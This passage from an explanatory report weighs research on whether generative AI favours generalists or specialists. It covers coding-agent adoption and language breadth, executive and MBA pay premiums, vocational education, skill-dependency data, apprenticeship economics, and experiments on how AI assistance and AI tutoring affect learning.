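Their theory explains why an agent might lead developers into unfamiliar programming languages. Suppose a Python developer thinks a small tool in Rust is worth 10 hours of work, but learning enough Rust to write it would take 25 hours. The developer doesn't bother. If an agent can write the tool and the developer needs only 6 hours to describe and check it, the project becomes worthwhile. The agent makes a difference to projects of middling value, because a tool worth 40 hours would have been worth writing anyway and one worth 3 hours still isn't.

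To test this, Quispe and Xu examined 3.2 million commits, which are saved sets of changes to code. Claude Code marks the commits it helps write, so they could date each developer's first visible use of it. They compared developers who had just adopted it with others who would adopt it later. The table shows the estimated change in the number of programming languages a developer used each month.

| Languages used in a month | Month of adoption | One month later | Two months later |
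|---|---|---|---|
| All commits | +2.5 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Only commits not marked as Claude's | +1.7 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Languages new to the developer | +1.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 |

Developers averaged 0.9 languages a month before adoption. The increase shrank quickly and was close to zero by the second half of the first year. Developers kept some of their new breadth for a few months, but mostly by making more commits, since each commit involved no more languages than before.

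Quispe and Xu distinguish between what developers can produce and what they know. A Python developer who delivers a Rust program by directing an agent has not necessarily learned to write Rust. About two-thirds of the initial increase remains when they exclude every commit marked as Claude's, so developers also seem to have worked in more languages themselves. But people can remove the mark, and some of the remaining commits may have involved AI too.

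The increase of 2.5 languages probably overstates how much Claude Code broadened people's work. The starting average is low because it includes months without any public activity. In months when developers used any programming language, they used 2.9 on average, which implies that they were active in only about three months out of ten. In the month of adoption, every developer made at least one public commit by definition. If they had all used their normal number of languages for an active month, the average would have risen by 2.0 without anyone's work becoming broader. This matters less for developers who had been active in at least half of the earlier months. Their increase was still 2.1, but they started only 0.7 new languages, compared with 1.2 in the full group.

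Selection could inflate the figures further. A developer who has already decided to build something in Rust may install Claude Code for that project, and would have used a new language that month anyway. Activity also began to rise the month before adoption, as one would expect if a new project came first. Quispe and Xu tested false adoption dates a year earlier and found no increase. That makes a general trend unlikely but can't rule out new projects as the cause, so they don't claim to have shown that Claude Code caused the change. Xu works for GitHub, which sells a competing assistant, Copilot.

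An earlier study suggests that AI can broaden work in one way while narrowing it in another. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) found that open-source developers with access to Copilot explored more new things, but also spent more of their effort on coding and less on managing projects. They also worked more on their own, and the effects were larger for less able developers.

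However, programmers who use more languages are still working within programming. Moving from Python to Rust is closer to the marketing specialists' move into web articles than to a software developer's move into marketing, so neither study shows that AI lets specialists work across distant fields.

### If everyone can enter a new field

If AI lets most people work in a second field, breadth will be common and employers will have less reason to pay for it. For example, an employer might pay Karl extra because few applicants can both manage a database and keep the accounts. If AI helps Ines, an accountant, manage the database, the employer can hire her instead.

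Frank Nagle, who worked on the Copilot study, calculated that developers who use tools like Copilot to learn new programming languages could add $1,683 a year to their earning potential, according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Beyond Productivity*. This rough calculation relies on some languages paying better than others. Estimates of what breadth is worth can easily miss that this difference in pay may shrink if many developers can suddenly work in the better-paid languages.

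Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) argue in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* that language models make "generalist cognition" cheaper, just as steam power made mechanical work cheaper. When something becomes cheaper, its substitutes lose value and the things people need alongside it gain value. They therefore expect routine writing to lose value and the ability to oversee AI's work to gain it. Their argument rests on economic principles, and they do not estimate the effect on generalists' pay.

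In *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) estimate how easier entry could affect pay. In their model, AI makes workers more productive, which raises demand for them, but it also reduces the expertise a job requires, so more people can compete for it. Whether pay rises depends on which effect is larger. They used language models to rate how much expertise each of 19,265 tasks requires with and without AI.

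They found that more expert occupations tend to gain more newly qualified people, but the number falls sharply at the very top, where few people come close to qualifying even with AI's help. In their projections, productivity gains outweigh the effect of easier entry overall, and pay differences between occupations grow. But occupations in the upper middle lose a meaningful part of the extra pay for scarce skills, so a second field at that level may be a poor choice for somebody who wants to earn more by being broad.

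Hosseini and Lichtinger also modelled how long people take to retrain for each occupation, since a nurse, for example, can move into medicine more easily than into law. About 80% of the effect of easier entry on pay differences occurs within nine years, so a scarce combination of fields might keep part of its value for some time. These figures depend on language models' estimates of how much expertise AI can replace, which are hard to check. The researchers' model also does not include generalists, so it can be used to study how pay changes within a field but not how it changes for someone who combines two.

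The GitHub data offer some direct evidence that AI makes breadth less distinctive. Among the more active developers, those who had used few languages started 0.98 new ones in the month they adopted AI, while those who had already used many started 0.30. Among the less active, the figures were 2.39 and 1.02. The specialists were catching up, at least in what they could produce, but part of the difference is unavoidable because someone who already uses many languages has fewer left to start.

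### Choosing and combining the work

A generalist could reply that breadth becomes more valuable when AI makes work in every field easier to produce, because somebody still has to decide what to make, fit the parts together and notice what is wrong. The results from IG and BCG partly support this. IG's marketing specialists didn't usually write web articles, but they knew what a good one looked like. At BCG, consultants with some coding experience and ChatGPT came close to the data scientists on two of the three tasks. Somebody who knows a little about several fields may therefore be able to use AI well in more of them.

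The same results are evidence against relying on AI alone for breadth. Karl, who has kept a theatre's books, might notice that AI has left some receipts out of the accounts, but a programmer who has never done bookkeeping probably wouldn't.

Knowing the field isn't always enough either. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an earlier experiment with 758 people at BCG, consultants did about 19 percentage points worse with AI on a task the AI got wrong. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* attributes this to a lack of expertise in the field. But BCG describes the work as within the consultants' abilities, so some may have known enough to spot the errors and trusted the AI anyway.

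The Procter & Gamble experiment provides the most information about how well people choose between ideas. Each person or pair came up with five ideas and picked one to develop. Choosing at random would find the best idea 20% of the time. Pairs without AI found it about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. The ideas chosen with AI's help were still better on average, because AI had improved all five. This fits the view that good judgement stays scarce when ideas become easy to produce, but pairs of specialists from different fields chose best, not individual generalists.

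Pairs with AI were also the most likely to produce exceptional work. About 15% of them wrote a proposal that ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 8% of individuals with AI and 6% of individuals without it. Only the pairs' improvement over individuals without AI was statistically significant. The difference between pairs with AI and individuals with AI narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, an employer who wants the best ideas still has a reason to bring two specialists together.

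None of these experiments compared generalists with specialists. They grouped people by their current job or by their experience of one skill, so a marketing specialist at IG could have had a broad background or a narrow one. The experiments therefore did not test whether a generalist with AI chooses and combines work better than a specialist with AI.

The participants also had more experience than most beginners. Those at Procter & Gamble had worked there for more than ten years on average, and may have learned on the job much of what they needed to judge the AI's suggestions. A new graduate would have less knowledge to judge them with.

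## Have people with broad skills earned more, before and since generative AI?

Unlike the experiments with AI, other studies have directly compared the careers of generalists and specialists. Before generative AI, chief executives with varied careers earned more than those with narrow ones, and the same was true among some graduates of a leading business school. We can't infer much from either result about someone looking for a first job at 22. The most detailed study of the years since 2022 links diverse skills to slightly more promotions and job moves, but also to lower-paid occupations.

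### Chief executives who changed companies and industries

Custódio, Ferreira and Matos (2012) give the clearest estimate of the pay premium for generalists in *Generalists versus Specialists*. They collected the career histories of 4,451 chief executives of companies in the S&P 1,500 share index between 1993 and 2007. They counted each executive's earlier positions, employers and industries, and noted whether the executive had already been a chief executive elsewhere or had worked for a conglomerate. They combined these five measures into one score, in which the numbers of employers and industries count most.

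Executives above the median on this index earned 19% more than those below it, or nearly a million dollars a year, after adjusting for differences between companies and for the executives' age, tenure and education. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index went with 12% more pay. An executive one standard deviation above average in positions, employers and industries, and average in the other two respects, scores 0.89 and would earn about 11% more.

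The unadjusted gap was much larger, reaching $3.4 million in 2000, so most of it must come from other differences between the two groups, probably including the size of the companies they ran.

The economists also compared the pay of each executive who had worked in several industries with that of people who had stayed in one. For someone who had worked in retail and chemicals, for example, they averaged the typical pay of chief executives who had worked only in retail and of those who had worked only in chemicals. The executives with mixed careers earned more than these averages in every year.

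The index in this study mostly measures how much people have moved around, so some of the executives it counts as specialists may have broad skills. An executive who ran production, then marketing, then finance at a single company would score low on employers and industries. The economists' explanation for the premium also depends on mobility. Executives whose skills are useful at other companies can ask for more pay because they can threaten to leave, which is harder for someone whose knowledge is useful at only one company.

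Generalists might earn more simply because they are more talented. To check, Custódio and colleagues compared the same people at different times and still found a premium. But the index covers a person's career before the current job, so it changes mainly when somebody becomes chief executive of another company. That makes it hard to separate the reward for breadth from the raise that persuades people to move. They also found no significant relation between the index and company performance, so there is no clear sign that generalists' companies did better or worse.

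The premium was higher when companies hired someone to carry out a restructuring or an acquisition, and in industries that had been through regulatory or technological upheaval, such as telecommunications. This fits the argument that employers need adaptable people during change. However, the study covered only chief executives. Because it left out people with varied careers who never reached that position, it can't show whether such a career is a good bet for someone starting out.

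### Business school graduates going into banking

*The Specialist Discount* (Merluzzi and Phillips, 2016) studied people closer to the start of their careers, students who received an MBA from a leading US business school in 2008 and 2009. Graduates who had focused on investment banking were less than half as likely to receive more than one job offer as similar graduates who entered banking without that focus. Their starting bonuses were more than $20,000 lower.

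In an earlier draft, Merluzzi and Phillips (2014) analysed 378 graduates, including those who chose careers outside banking. A banker counted as focused only if they had worked in finance before business school, concentrated in finance there, joined the investment banking club, interned in banking and then accepted a banking job. About 60% of those who went into banking met all five conditions. The researchers later changed how they measured focus and reported that the results still held.

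The bonus gap is large relative to the bankers' median bonus of $60,000. The difference in offers affected fewer people, because 84% of the bankers had only one offer. If focused graduates were exactly half as likely as the others to have several offers, about 11% of them and 23% of the others would have had more than one.

Merluzzi and Phillips argue that specialising hurts job applicants when employers can already judge their quality reliably, applicants have chosen their own experience, and specialists are common. A leading business school meets all three conditions. It admits few of the people who apply, and banks then interview its students repeatedly and watch many of them work for a summer. Once a bank knows that everyone on its list can do the job, it learns little from another finance internship, while experience in something else makes a candidate stand out.

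A simpler reason for the smaller bonuses may be that banks don't have to offer as much to students who have spent years preparing for banking, since those students are unlikely to leave for consulting firms. If so, breadth raises pay by giving people other jobs they could take, as with the chief executives.

Tulane University's *It pays to be well rounded* reports that the researchers also found evidence of the specialist discount outside banking, in marketing and corporate finance.

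Employers know much less about new graduates applying for ordinary office jobs, and AI-written applications have made it harder to tell good applicants from bad. Under those conditions, Merluzzi and Phillips expect a focused record to help, because it reassures an employer that the person can do the work. They cite Leung's research on freelance programmers, in which people with a coherent set of past projects were more likely to win work. Modest variety also helped, but programmers whose records looked erratic did worst. They also cite Zuckerman and colleagues' study of film actors, which found that specialising in one genre early on brought more work in that genre, although it could limit an actor later.

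So Karl's biology, programming and bookkeeping might impress an employer who already knew he was good at all three, but one who had only his CV might reasonably wonder whether he was good at any of them. Everyone in the business school comparison got a job, so the study can't show whether breadth makes people more likely to get one.

### General and vocational education over a working life

A broad education might help people later in their careers even if it doesn't help at first. Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2015) tested this in *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle*, using 1990s surveys of men aged 16 to 65. In 11 countries where vocational education is common, they compared men whose education had prepared them for particular occupations with men who had followed academic programmes.

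At 16, men with a general education were 6.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than men with a vocational one. The gap narrowed by 2.1 points with every ten years of age, so from about 49 the men with a general education were more likely to have a job. Also adjusting for literacy test scores raised that age to about 54.

The pattern was strongest in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, where many young people learn a trade as apprentices. A 2006 German survey of 118,604 men gave similar results. To check that older men with vocational training weren't leaving work simply because they were physically worn out, Hanushek and colleagues excluded occupations where most workers often stand. Men with a general education still started 13.6 points behind, caught up at about 43 and were 11.5 points ahead by 65.

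Austrian records of plant closures provide a further check, because workers don't choose when a plant closes. After a closure, younger blue-collar workers, who tend to have more vocational training, found work more often than white-collar workers of the same age, but blue-collar workers over 50 found it less often than their white-collar peers. The wider pattern in the apprenticeship countries may be partly because people with a general education were more likely to receive further training as they got older.

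These results support the idea that general education makes people more adaptable, but the benefit arrives late. A rough calculation from the 11-country figures suggests that a man with a general education would spend about seven months less in work between the ages of 20 and 65, because the early losses slightly outweigh the later gains. In the German figures, the losses and gains nearly cancel out. These calculations leave out differences in pay. The gap at the start is also less reliable than the change with age, because different kinds of people choose the two kinds of education.

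The economists found no such pattern in a group of four countries with little vocational education, including the United States, possibly because general and vocational courses are harder to tell apart there. Most of the evidence that a general education protects older workers comes from countries whose school systems are unlike the American one.

General education is also different from skill breadth. Hanushek and colleagues classified a university degree in any subject as general, so Ines's accounting degree and Karl's biology degree would both count. The study compares both of them with someone who trained as an electrician.

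Their method assumes that today's young workers will eventually fare as today's older workers do, and AI could make that assumption false. The men in these surveys lived through changes that made many trades obsolete. Generative AI affects office work more than manual work, and it may replace written knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice. If so, a young electrician who learned on the job could keep an advantage for longer than earlier apprentices did.

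### Whether faster change favours generalists

Noah Smith and Scott Young both expect rapid change to favour people with broad skills. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili found evidence of the opposite in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, a study of mathematicians that used the collapse of the Soviet Union to examine what happens when a field suddenly speeds up. Soviet mathematicians had been ahead in some subfields, such as integral equations and Fourier analysis, but the government had kept much of their work secret. When that work became available around 1990, those subfields advanced quickly, while others changed much less.

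The researchers followed 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union from 1980 to 2000. They measured breadth by how each person's papers were spread over 33 subfields:

breadth = 1 − √(sum of the squared shares of papers in each subfield)

Someone who published in only one subfield scores 0 and counts as a specialist. Someone who split their papers equally between two scores 1 − √(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.29, just enough to count as a generalist. The study leaves out most people in between.

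Teodoridis and colleagues found that generalist researchers did best in subfields where change was slower, while specialists improved relative to them where change sped up. The study measured performance by the number of papers, how often other researchers cited those papers, and how many were among the most cited 5%. Specialists also became more attractive as collaborators in the fast-moving subfields.

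The explanation is that new ideas usually combine existing ones. In a slow-moving field, specialists gradually use up the good combinations, so it helps to bring in ideas from elsewhere. When many new results arrive at once, there is plenty to combine within the field, and specialists can use the results sooner than generalists, who have to keep up with several fields.

If AI speeds up a field in the same way, people with deep knowledge of it should benefit most, at least at first, but the comparison is imperfect. In 1990, a generalist had to work through the Soviet papers without help, whereas someone who knows a field only slightly can now ask a language model to explain new results. The Soviet papers also gave specialists more material to work with, while AI can do part of their job. They may therefore be no better off when their field moves quickly because AI is solving its problems.

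The result also seems to conflict with the higher premium for generalist chief executives in industries going through upheaval. Both findings could be right, because a mathematician has to use the new results personally, while a chief executive decides how the company should respond to a change and can ask specialists to work out the details. Few beginners have specialists to ask, so in this respect their work is more like the mathematician's.

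None of the mathematicians was a beginner, though. The researchers included only people who had published at least four papers before the collapse, partly because they couldn't otherwise tell a specialist from a newcomer. Even the generalists were specialists by most people's standards, since all their subfields belonged to theoretical mathematics. The study also measured their research rather than their pay.

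### Skills and careers since 2022

The largest study of breadth since generative AI came into wide use is *Navigating the skill diversity frontier*, by Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany. It uses the LinkedIn profiles of about 2.4 million US workers who had listed at least five skills before 2022. The researchers measured their skills between 2020 and 2022 and their careers between 2023 and 2025, so a job taken in the later period couldn't affect the skills measured in the earlier one.

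The measure of specialisation is based on which of 16,753 skills build on others. For example, if most people who list machine learning also list statistics, but most people who list statistics don't list machine learning, then statistics counts as the more general skill. Workers count as specialised if many of their skills come at the end of chains that run from general skills to the ones that build on them.

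Diversity measures how evenly a worker's skills are spread over 12 domains, such as finance or software. If Karl lists four skills in research, four in software and four in finance, his diversity is 3, because his skills are spread equally over three domains. If Ines lists ten skills in finance and two in leadership, hers is about 1.6 rather than 2, because most of her skills are in finance.

Somebody can score high on both diversity and specialisation, for example by having advanced skills in auditing and databases. On average, diversity rises with specialisation up to a point and then falls, presumably because developing the deepest expertise leaves little time for anything else.

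The table shows how outcomes differed between workers one standard deviation apart on each measure. The estimates adjust for age, gender, education, industry, type of work, the number of skills listed and how actively people used LinkedIn.

| Outcome | More specialised | More diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions per 1,000 workers | No clear difference | +2 |
| Moves to another role at a similar level, per 1,000 | +0.7 | +1 |
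| Such moves into work less exposed to AI, per 1,000 | No clear difference | +1 |
| Workers who added an AI skill, per 1,000 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| New skills listed per worker | +0.16 | +0.22 |
| Typical wage in the worker's occupation | +17% | −21% |

Less specialised workers won more promotions than specialised ones, the opposite of what Carpanelli and colleagues had expected. When they labelled each worker as a specialist or not, instead of measuring specialisation on a scale, specialists were 0.4 percentage points less likely to be promoted.

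Apart from the wage figures, most of the differences are very small. In the study's charts, roughly 3% to 5% of workers moved into less exposed roles at a similar level, so one more move per 1,000 workers hardly changes a person's chances. With data on 1.6 million people, even tiny differences can be statistically significant.

After the adjustments, diverse workers were slightly less likely to add an AI skill, and specialised workers were more likely to. Carpanelli and colleagues describe diverse workers as more likely to take up AI skills, which matches the simple averages but not the adjusted results. Only about 1% of workers or fewer added an AI skill, so an extra one per 1,000 is a larger relative difference than the others. The adjusted results suggest that AI skills often build on specialised technical knowledge that people already have.

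Hasan and colleagues offer a reason why companies might want such people. A chatbot is simple to use because the difficult work happens elsewhere. Somebody has to manage the data, check that the system follows regulations and fix it when it fails. They expect much of this work to go to specialists. Their argument doesn't establish how much employers will pay for the work, and Upwork's clients offered hardly any more per hour for AI-related projects.

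### Why the wage figures don't settle the matter

The wage result is weaker evidence against a generalist premium than it looks, because it doesn't measure what individuals earn. LinkedIn has no record of people's pay, so the researchers gave each worker the national median wage for their occupation. If Karl and Ines both became accountants, they would have the same wage in the data even if one earned twice as much. The result shows that people with diverse skills tend to work in lower-paid occupations, but not whether they earn less than specialists in the same occupation.

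The size of the wage differences is also doubtful. One of the study's charts shows average log wages on a scale from about 5.5 to 7.25, but the natural logarithm of a $50,000 annual salary is about 10.8. The researchers may have used different units or handled missing wages unusually. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the 17% and 21% figures.

People choose which skills to list on a profile, and someone looking for a new job may list a wider range to attract more employers. That person would appear to have more diverse skills and would also be more likely to move. The researchers adjusted for how often people had updated their profiles, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. They report associations and don't claim that diverse skills caused anyone to move.

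They do claim that the most adaptable workers combine depth with breadth. To test this, they compared each worker's diversity with the highest diversity among people who were about equally specialised, and called the result a frontier score. If the highest diversity in Karl's group were 6, his score would be 0.5. But for all six outcomes, a higher frontier score pointed in the same direction as higher diversity alone, so the score may be little more than another measure of diversity. A better test would be whether breadth helps deeply specialised workers more than it helps others.

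### What the results mean for the advice

There is some evidence that generalists earn more among chief executives and graduates of a top business school. Employers already had good evidence that people in both groups were able. In the LinkedIn data, broad skills went with lower-paid occupations, so there is no good reason to think that most workers with broad skills earn this premium.

It is still unknown whether AI has raised the return to breadth. The LinkedIn study has no matching estimates from before 2022, and it doesn't compare the value of breadth in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Workers with broad skills might have been just as likely to win promotions ten years earlier. The pay gap between generalist and specialist chief executives grew during the 1990s and shrank after 2000, but generative AI caused neither change.

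The evidence that breadth protects workers is somewhat better. General education helped older men stay in work in several European countries, and people with diverse skills have moved into jobs less exposed to AI slightly more often since 2022. But neither study followed people whose main task AI had taken over, so neither shows how much breadth would protect their income.

There is least evidence on whether breadth helps a beginner get hired. The LinkedIn study mostly covers people who were already established, because few people who left university in 2025 would have listed five skills on the site before 2022. The research on actors and freelance programmers suggests that newcomers find work more easily with a clear speciality, but both groups are hired for one project at a time.

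## Can a beginner become a useful generalist without specialising first?

Many of the generalists whom employers praise for directing AI started as specialists. Years in one field taught them to notice when work is wrong, and they now apply that judgement to a wider range of tasks. A beginner who has only their breadth may be unable to check AI's work in any field. Nobody seems to have compared people who learned several fields from the start with people who specialised first and broadened later. The indirect evidence favours building strong general skills and then depth in one field, but AI is taking over much of the simple work that used to give beginners that depth.

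In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano uses "supervision threshold" to mean the level of skill a person needs to oversee AI. Someone below it competes with AI, while someone above it can use AI to do more. Drafting a standard employment contract takes less skill than the threshold, but recognising that an unusual business needs a different contract takes more. Each field presumably has its own threshold, so a person who knows a little about three fields might not reach it in any of them.

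### Skills that rest on other skills

In *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital*, Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues (2025) studied which skills people need before they can use others. They used US surveys that rate, from 0 to 7, how much of each skill nearly a thousand occupations require. Of the 120 skills, abilities and kinds of knowledge, they classed 31 as general, because most occupations need a fair amount of them, and 46 as specific, because few do. The rest fell in between.

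The researchers inferred which skills depend on others much as the LinkedIn study of diverse skills did, but they used the skills that occupations require instead of those that people list. Suppose 40 out of 100 occupations require mathematics, 10 require programming and 9 require both. Programming then seems to depend on mathematics, because 90% of the occupations that require programming also require mathematics, while fewer than a quarter of those that require mathematics also require programming. But a common skill will appear alongside almost any other. Chance alone would lead us to expect 4 of the 10 programming occupations to require mathematics, so the researchers counted only pairs of skills that occur together more often than chance would explain.

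The result is a set of chains that run from general skills to specific ones, such as from reasoning through mathematics to programming. Hosseinioun and colleagues call specific skills that fit this pattern "nested". Repairing equipment is a specific skill but isn't nested, because it depends much less on general skills.

Occupations that require more nested skills pay more, but this premium almost disappears when Hosseinioun and colleagues compare occupations with similar requirements for general skills. Un-nested skills are associated with lower pay overall, but with slightly higher pay in the same comparison. The researchers conclude that specialised skills raise pay mainly when they build on general skills. Their figures would also fit a simpler explanation, in which employers mostly pay for general skills and specialised skills tend to come with them.

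The evidence for adding depth comes more from career histories than from pay data. In 20 million CVs, people moved into jobs that required more of both general and nested skills. The general skill requirements rose faster over the first few job changes, and then both rose at a similar rate. People therefore keep building general skills as they specialise. A negotiator, for example, still needs to get better at critical thinking to handle harder negotiations.

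This supports building a broad base before specialising, but the base consists of skills such as reasoning and speaking, not knowledge of several fields. Ines, who has strong general skills and an accounting degree, fits the pattern better than Karl, who has started three fields and works poorly in groups. If Karl divides his time equally between biology, programming and bookkeeping, he may never get far enough in any of them to do the better-paid work.

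*Nested Skills in Labor Ecosystems* (2024), an earlier version of the study, acknowledges that the order in which individuals learn skills is an inference. The researchers observed what occupations require, and employers might demand certain skills together for reasons unrelated to learning. Their comparison of skill requirements over time also ends in 2019. If AI can now supply some of the mathematics a programmer used to need, parts of the chain may matter less.

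### How novices pay for their training

People gain much of their depth at work, but Gary Becker pointed out that a firm has little reason to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the person afterwards. Employers have got round this by having juniors do useful work while they learn. According to Silicon Continent, a law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts, which covers the associate's salary and helps pay for the training.

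*Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) models this exchange. The novice has no money to pay for training, can leave at any time, and stays only to learn more. If the expert taught everything at once, the novice would leave, so the expert teaches gradually and keeps what the novice produces in the meantime.

The published version, Garicano and Rayo (2017), shows that the expert should start by teaching the novice enough for free to produce 1/e, or about 37%, of a fully trained person's output. The novice then earns the remaining knowledge by working.

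A simplified example shows where this fraction comes from. Suppose a fully trained auditor produces $100,000 of work a year, and both sides discount future income at a continuous rate of 10% a year. A novice will work unpaid for ten years to reach that level only if the work they can already do is worth no more than $37,000 a year. With better skills than that, they would do better to leave. Over the whole training period, the value of the novice's work to the firm, in today's money, is:

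value to the firm = novice's starting output × years of training

A ten-year apprenticeship gives the highest total, $368,000. A five-year apprenticeship would let the firm start the novice at $61,000, but the total would be only $303,000. With fifteen years, the novice would have to start at $22,000, and the total would be $335,000.

If AI can do $90,000 of audit work a year by itself, a novice is no use to the firm until they can do better, so the firm has to teach them up to that level for free. The novice then has so little left to learn that they will stay for only about a year. The table assumes that teaching a novice costs the firm $200,000 in senior staff's time, however long it takes.

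| Situation | AI's yearly output alone | Trained auditor's yearly output | Years of training | Value of novice's work | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | $100,000 | 10 | $368,000 | $168,000 |
| AI does simple work | $60,000 | $100,000 | 5.1 | $306,000 | $106,000 |
| AI does most of the work | $90,000 | $100,000 | 1.05 | $95,000 | −$105,000 |
| AI also makes experts more productive | $90,000 | $250,000 | 10 | $920,000 | $720,000 |

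In the third case, the firm would lose money by training anyone. In the last, training pays better than it did before AI, because the novice has much more to learn. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) quotes Rayo describing this as a race between the floor and the ceiling.

According to Garicano and Rayo's newer paper, *Training in the Age of AI*, training is certain to be at least as profitable as before if a fully trained person produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who can only just outperform AI. The ratio in the last row is 2.78, just above that threshold. Below the threshold, training gets shorter and may stop being worthwhile, although it is still worthwhile in the second row.

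The model describes one firm's incentives and doesn't measure how many firms have reached the point where training loses money. It also leaves out one reason to train juniors, which is that firms will eventually need new seniors. But each firm can hope to hire people its rivals have trained, and that stops working if the rivals do the same. A beginner who wants to learn three fields at work also has to find an employer with useful simple work in all three.

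### Simple work that no longer reaches juniors

*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, July 2026), a study of software engineers in South Korea, describes what can happen when the exchange breaks down. It draws on interviews with six experienced engineers and eight students or recent graduates who were about to enter the field.

The experienced engineers said AI let them do work they would once have given to juniors. A start-up founder had let many junior engineers go in late 2025 and noticed no effect on productivity. He asked, "What can a junior engineer do better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription?" Yet he had started out doing junior work himself, writing code to instructions and testing it every day. He believed that this experience had taught his generation to judge AI's output, and that the next generation would not be able to.

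An engineer at a large company disagreed, and said juniors there did much the same work as before, with AI as an extra tool. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect juniors' work at large companies, but one or two interviews of each kind are too few to test this.

The students said they were also getting less practice at university. One had received the same grade in two related courses but felt he had learned much more in the one where he didn't rely on AI. In the other, he had mostly got better at using ChatGPT. He had wanted to do his assignments alone, but his classmates were getting nearly perfect scores with AI and he couldn't risk falling behind. Meanwhile, one of the senior engineers said he looked for applicants who had worked directly with real data.

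Yu and Moon found their participants through their own networks, and all had studied computer science or electrical engineering. The interviews can show how juniors lose practice but not how often they do. The students hadn't started their careers, so the evidence about workplaces comes only from the seniors.

### Whether people learn less when AI helps

Experiments provide better evidence that relying on AI can reduce learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study for Anthropic, tested 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

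The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15% of the marks. Anthropic gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. Everyone in it completed both tasks, though, while four people in the other group ran out of time. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more about errors because they made more of them and had to fix them alone. If so, AI may keep people from developing the skill they most need to supervise it.

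How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% on the quiz, the two who had AI write the code and then asked about it averaged 86%, and the four who left all the coding to AI averaged 39%. But these groups were small, and the participants chose their own approach, so more motivated people may have asked better questions. The programmers also weren't complete beginners, since more than half had coded for at least seven years.

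*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading in a larger set of experiments. In the most careful of the arithmetic experiments, some participants solved 11 fraction problems with GPT-5 available, while the others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had been using AI got 71% right, compared with 77% for the others.

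Most people who used AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and they got 65% right afterwards. Those who had asked for hints or explanations got 76%, almost the same as people who had worked without AI. The two groups of AI users had done about equally well on a test beforehand, so ability is less likely to explain the difference. But each session lasted only about 15 minutes, and suddenly losing the assistant may have discouraged people.

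Studies of longer use support the same conclusion. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those given unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than other students on practice problems, but 17% worse in an exam without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to teams for elite contests. The best programmers may use AI to supplement practice rather than replace it, although other differences between the groups could explain the result.

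### The case that AI speeds up learning

AI can also teach. For *StudentBench* (2026), Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues gave 2,383 students an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, or an hour of unrelated videos. Those who were tutored either had a human tutor on a video call or messaged one of 13 AI tutors. All the students took a test before and after, without help.

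Students with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. Overall and in mathematics, their gains were statistically equivalent to those of students with human tutors, but the researchers couldn't establish equivalence for the verbal section alone. The cheapest AI tutor cost less than seven cents a session. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a smaller trial with 165 British pupils. Those tutored with the help of a Google model solved 66% of problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for those who had only human tutors.

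These results are consistent with the studies in which people learned less, because the tutors were meant to teach, while Shen and Tamkin's programmers had to finish a task as fast as possible, as people often do at work. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in a review of 20 studies that could establish cause and effect. AI improved students' work while they had access to it, but results were mixed once they lost access. Tools that guided students through the reasoning looked more promising than general chatbots.

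Enthusiastic summaries of this research deserve some caution. Barshay (2026) reports in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* that an audit found serious flaws in studies that combine earlier results on AI in education. Doing well on a test also doesn't show that someone has the tacit knowledge that comes from practice.

AI might help with that too, by letting juniors start on complex work sooner. Rayo expects this if the ceiling rises faster than the floor. A junior lawyer would then skip most of the routine paperwork, start with more advanced work and still have plenty to learn. One of the experienced engineers in South Korea thought that children who grow up building things with AI would begin their careers at a senior level.

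Some evidence suggests that employers want beginners with general skills. HEPI's *AI is raising the first rung* (2026) cites figures from the accountancy firm PwC showing that US entry-level roles requiring leadership, judgement and adaptability have grown by 35% since 2019, while other entry-level roles have declined by 10%. But new hires don't learn judgement just because a job requires it. Complex work speeds up their learning only if they can follow it and somebody corrects their mistakes.

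### What employers and universities are trying

One company in the South Korean study has designed newcomers' first tasks to help them learn. A new engineer starts with a change as small as adding a missing full stop to a live product, and takes it through review and release. AI could add the full stop in seconds, but doing the task teaches the newcomer how the team works. In later, larger tasks, the newcomer has to define the problem and find the right colleagues to ask. Finally, the team asks them to find a problem themselves and try to solve it.

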